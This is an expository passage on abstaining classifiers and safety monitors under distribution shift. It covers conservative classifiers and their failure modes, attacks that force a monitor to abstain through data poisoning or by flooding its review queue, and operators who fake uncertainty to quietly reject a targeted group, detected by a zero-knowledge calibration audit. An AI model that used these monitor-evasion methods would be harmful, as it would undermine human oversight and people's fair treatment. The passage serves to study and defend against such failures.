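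Later work has mostly been about computation. Finding the best-fitting rule is intractable for many simple classes of rules. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues explain in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) that learning in Goldwasser's model is probably also intractable for some very basic classes if the training distribution can be anything. They give much faster algorithms for training distributions of a known form, such as a Gaussian. Their filter compares test and training inputs that have the same predicted label, searching for a simple function of the input whose average is much higher in the test data. It then rejects the inputs on which that function is large. A guard's training texts are unlikely to follow a distribution as simple as a Gaussian. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) builds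 a selective learner region by region, using a separately trained classifier in some regions and abstaining in others.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to systems that act over many steps. A policy learns from an expert's recorded actions and also receives recordings from the new environment, which show the situations the expert met but not what the expert did. It then acts alongside a few validators, which are other policies consistent with the training recordings, and stops at the first step where one of them would act differently. The number of validators depends on the acceptable failure rate, not on the number of steps. If nine validators and a tenth policy are all drawn at random from the same pool, each is equally likely to be the first to differ from the acting policy, so the tenth differs strictly before the others at most one time in ten.

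Inputs may also arrive one at a time, with an attacker inserting as many as it likes among the ordinary ones. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) shows that if the attacker fixes the insertions in advance, a learner can make both its mistakes and its wrongful abstentions, meaning those on ordinary inputs, shrink toward zero as a share of all inputs. In earlier work, the learner needed to know the distribution of ordinary inputs. There is still a tradeoff between the two kinds of error. For some sets of rules, any learner facing a million inputs must expect either at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 wrongful abstentions. The guarantee also assumes that the learner sees the correct label after each input, or at least after each one it answers, which a monitor rarely does.

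### Conservative classifiers

A proposal from the AI alignment forums makes no assumption about the set of possible rules. Suppose a guard makes errors on at most 1% of inputs from its training distribution, and the system has a model that predicts how probable each possible next input is. A *conservative classifier* uses the guard's verdict on input x with probability

π(x) = min(1, b × p_train(x)/p_test(x))

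and otherwise hands the decision to a person. The constant b sets the degree of caution. In this invented example b is 2, and texts of the same kind are equally probable.

| Kind of text | Share of training data | Predicted share of new inputs | Chance of using the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe request | 10% | 5% | 100% |
| Chemistry homework | 1% | 4% | 50% |
| Tool call that sends an email | 0.01% | 5% | 0.4% |

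If the prediction is right, the share of new inputs on which the system uses a wrong verdict is at most b times the training error rate, or 2% here. An input that the guard gets wrong adds p_test(x) × π(x) to the new error rate, and the formula keeps that product at or below b × p_train(x). Summing these bounds over all the errors gives b times the training error rate, wherever the errors are. Among all policies with this guarantee, the one given by the formula uses the guard's verdict most often. The same argument works for any non-negative loss, so missed harms can count more than false alarms.

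To choose b, the designer weighs this limit against the expected cost of the withheld verdicts. If each of those costs k, and the guard's average cost on training inputs is at most 1, the total is at most

b + k × E[max(0, 1 − b × p_train(x)/p_test(x))]

where E averages over the predicted inputs. The designer picks the b that makes this smallest.

A wrong prediction can lead to a high error rate. Suppose the model predicts that the email tool calls will make up 0.02% of new inputs, and they turn out to be 10%. The formula then uses every verdict on them. These calls were only 0.01% of the training data, so the guard could be wrong on all of them and still meet its 1% limit in training. The error rate on new inputs could then reach 10%. Rejectron needs no prediction because it uses the actual inputs, but it does need a limited set of rules that contains the right one.

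The ratio can also be misleading. If each input carries a date, no new input could have come from the training data, so the system would withhold every verdict. The designer has to remove such details without removing those that matter. Using verdicts at random is awkward too, because a person who sends the same chemistry question twice may get a verdict once and a referral the next time. The calculation also doesn't account for one verdict changing which inputs arrive later, as when an agent retries a blocked action.

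### Forced abstention

Besides disguising harmful inputs as familiar ones, an attacker can try to make a monitor abstain too often. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes work by Lorenz et al. (2023) showing that an attacker can poison a classifier's training data so that many inputs trigger its fallback. The system then becomes less available or relies more on people.

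An attacker may need no access to the training data to flood a monitor with strange texts. Sending 200,000 strings of random characters to the service in the earlier example could double its review queue at almost no cost. The harmful messages in the queue would then wait longer or get a more hurried review.

The theorems above offer little protection, because they assume that abstaining on an attacker's inputs does little harm. Yu and Blanchard give it no penalty, and Goldwasser and colleagues place no limit on it. Kalai and Kanade penalize it by a fixed amount per case, but the actual harm per case grows once the reviewers fall behind. A service could limit deferrals per account, but it would then have to block or allow the excess automatically, and an attacker with many accounts could still fill the queue.

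### Dishonest abstention

An operator can also misuse its own reject option. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. It labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a long review, which many will abandon. A platform could treat messages from one political group the same way.

The researchers showed that this is feasible by fine-tuning classifiers to be less confident about a chosen group while still giving the correct label. With two labels, the training target might be 60% for the correct one and 40% for the other. The operator then sets its confidence threshold above 60%. In a test on loan data, the group was people under 35 with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans, about 2% of the cases. Accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after, so an audit of accuracy would not reveal the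 change.

A calibration check can detect the change, because the model is now right far more often than its stated confidence implies. But an auditor can't rely on confidence figures supplied by the lender, since a dishonest lender could invent them, and an honest one may not want to hand over its model for inspection. The proposed check uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data.

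1. The lender commits to its model, which prevents it from substituting another one later. It then proves that this model produced the probabilities it reports for a set of reference cases, which the auditor normally supplies.
2. Both parties run a protocol that sorts the cases into bins by confidence and adds up the confidence and the correct answers in each bin, while keeping these figures hidden from the auditor.
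3. The lender proves that the gap between average confidence and accuracy is below a published limit in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Checking each bin matters when the group is small. On the loan data, the overall calibration error rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%, but the gap in the affected bin was 11 percentage points.

The researchers acknowledge that an honest operator can fail the check. This is a serious limitation for guards, since many of those in the earlier tests had calibration errors above 10% without any tampering. Honest operators would first have to calibrate their guards on the kinds of text that the auditor uses. The check can also miss dishonesty if the reference set includes too few people from the targeted group. Detection became steadily less reliable as the researchers removed such cases.

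The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model, but about 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image for a network that estimated age from photographs. Checking 1,000 photographs would take almost four days on the laptop used for the estimates, and a language-model guard is far larger than that network.

The calibration check also covers only abstention based on confidence. An operator who uses a novelty score could leave one dialect out of the reference texts so that messages in that dialect look unfamiliar. The check would miss this because a novelty score doesn't estimate how often the guard is right.
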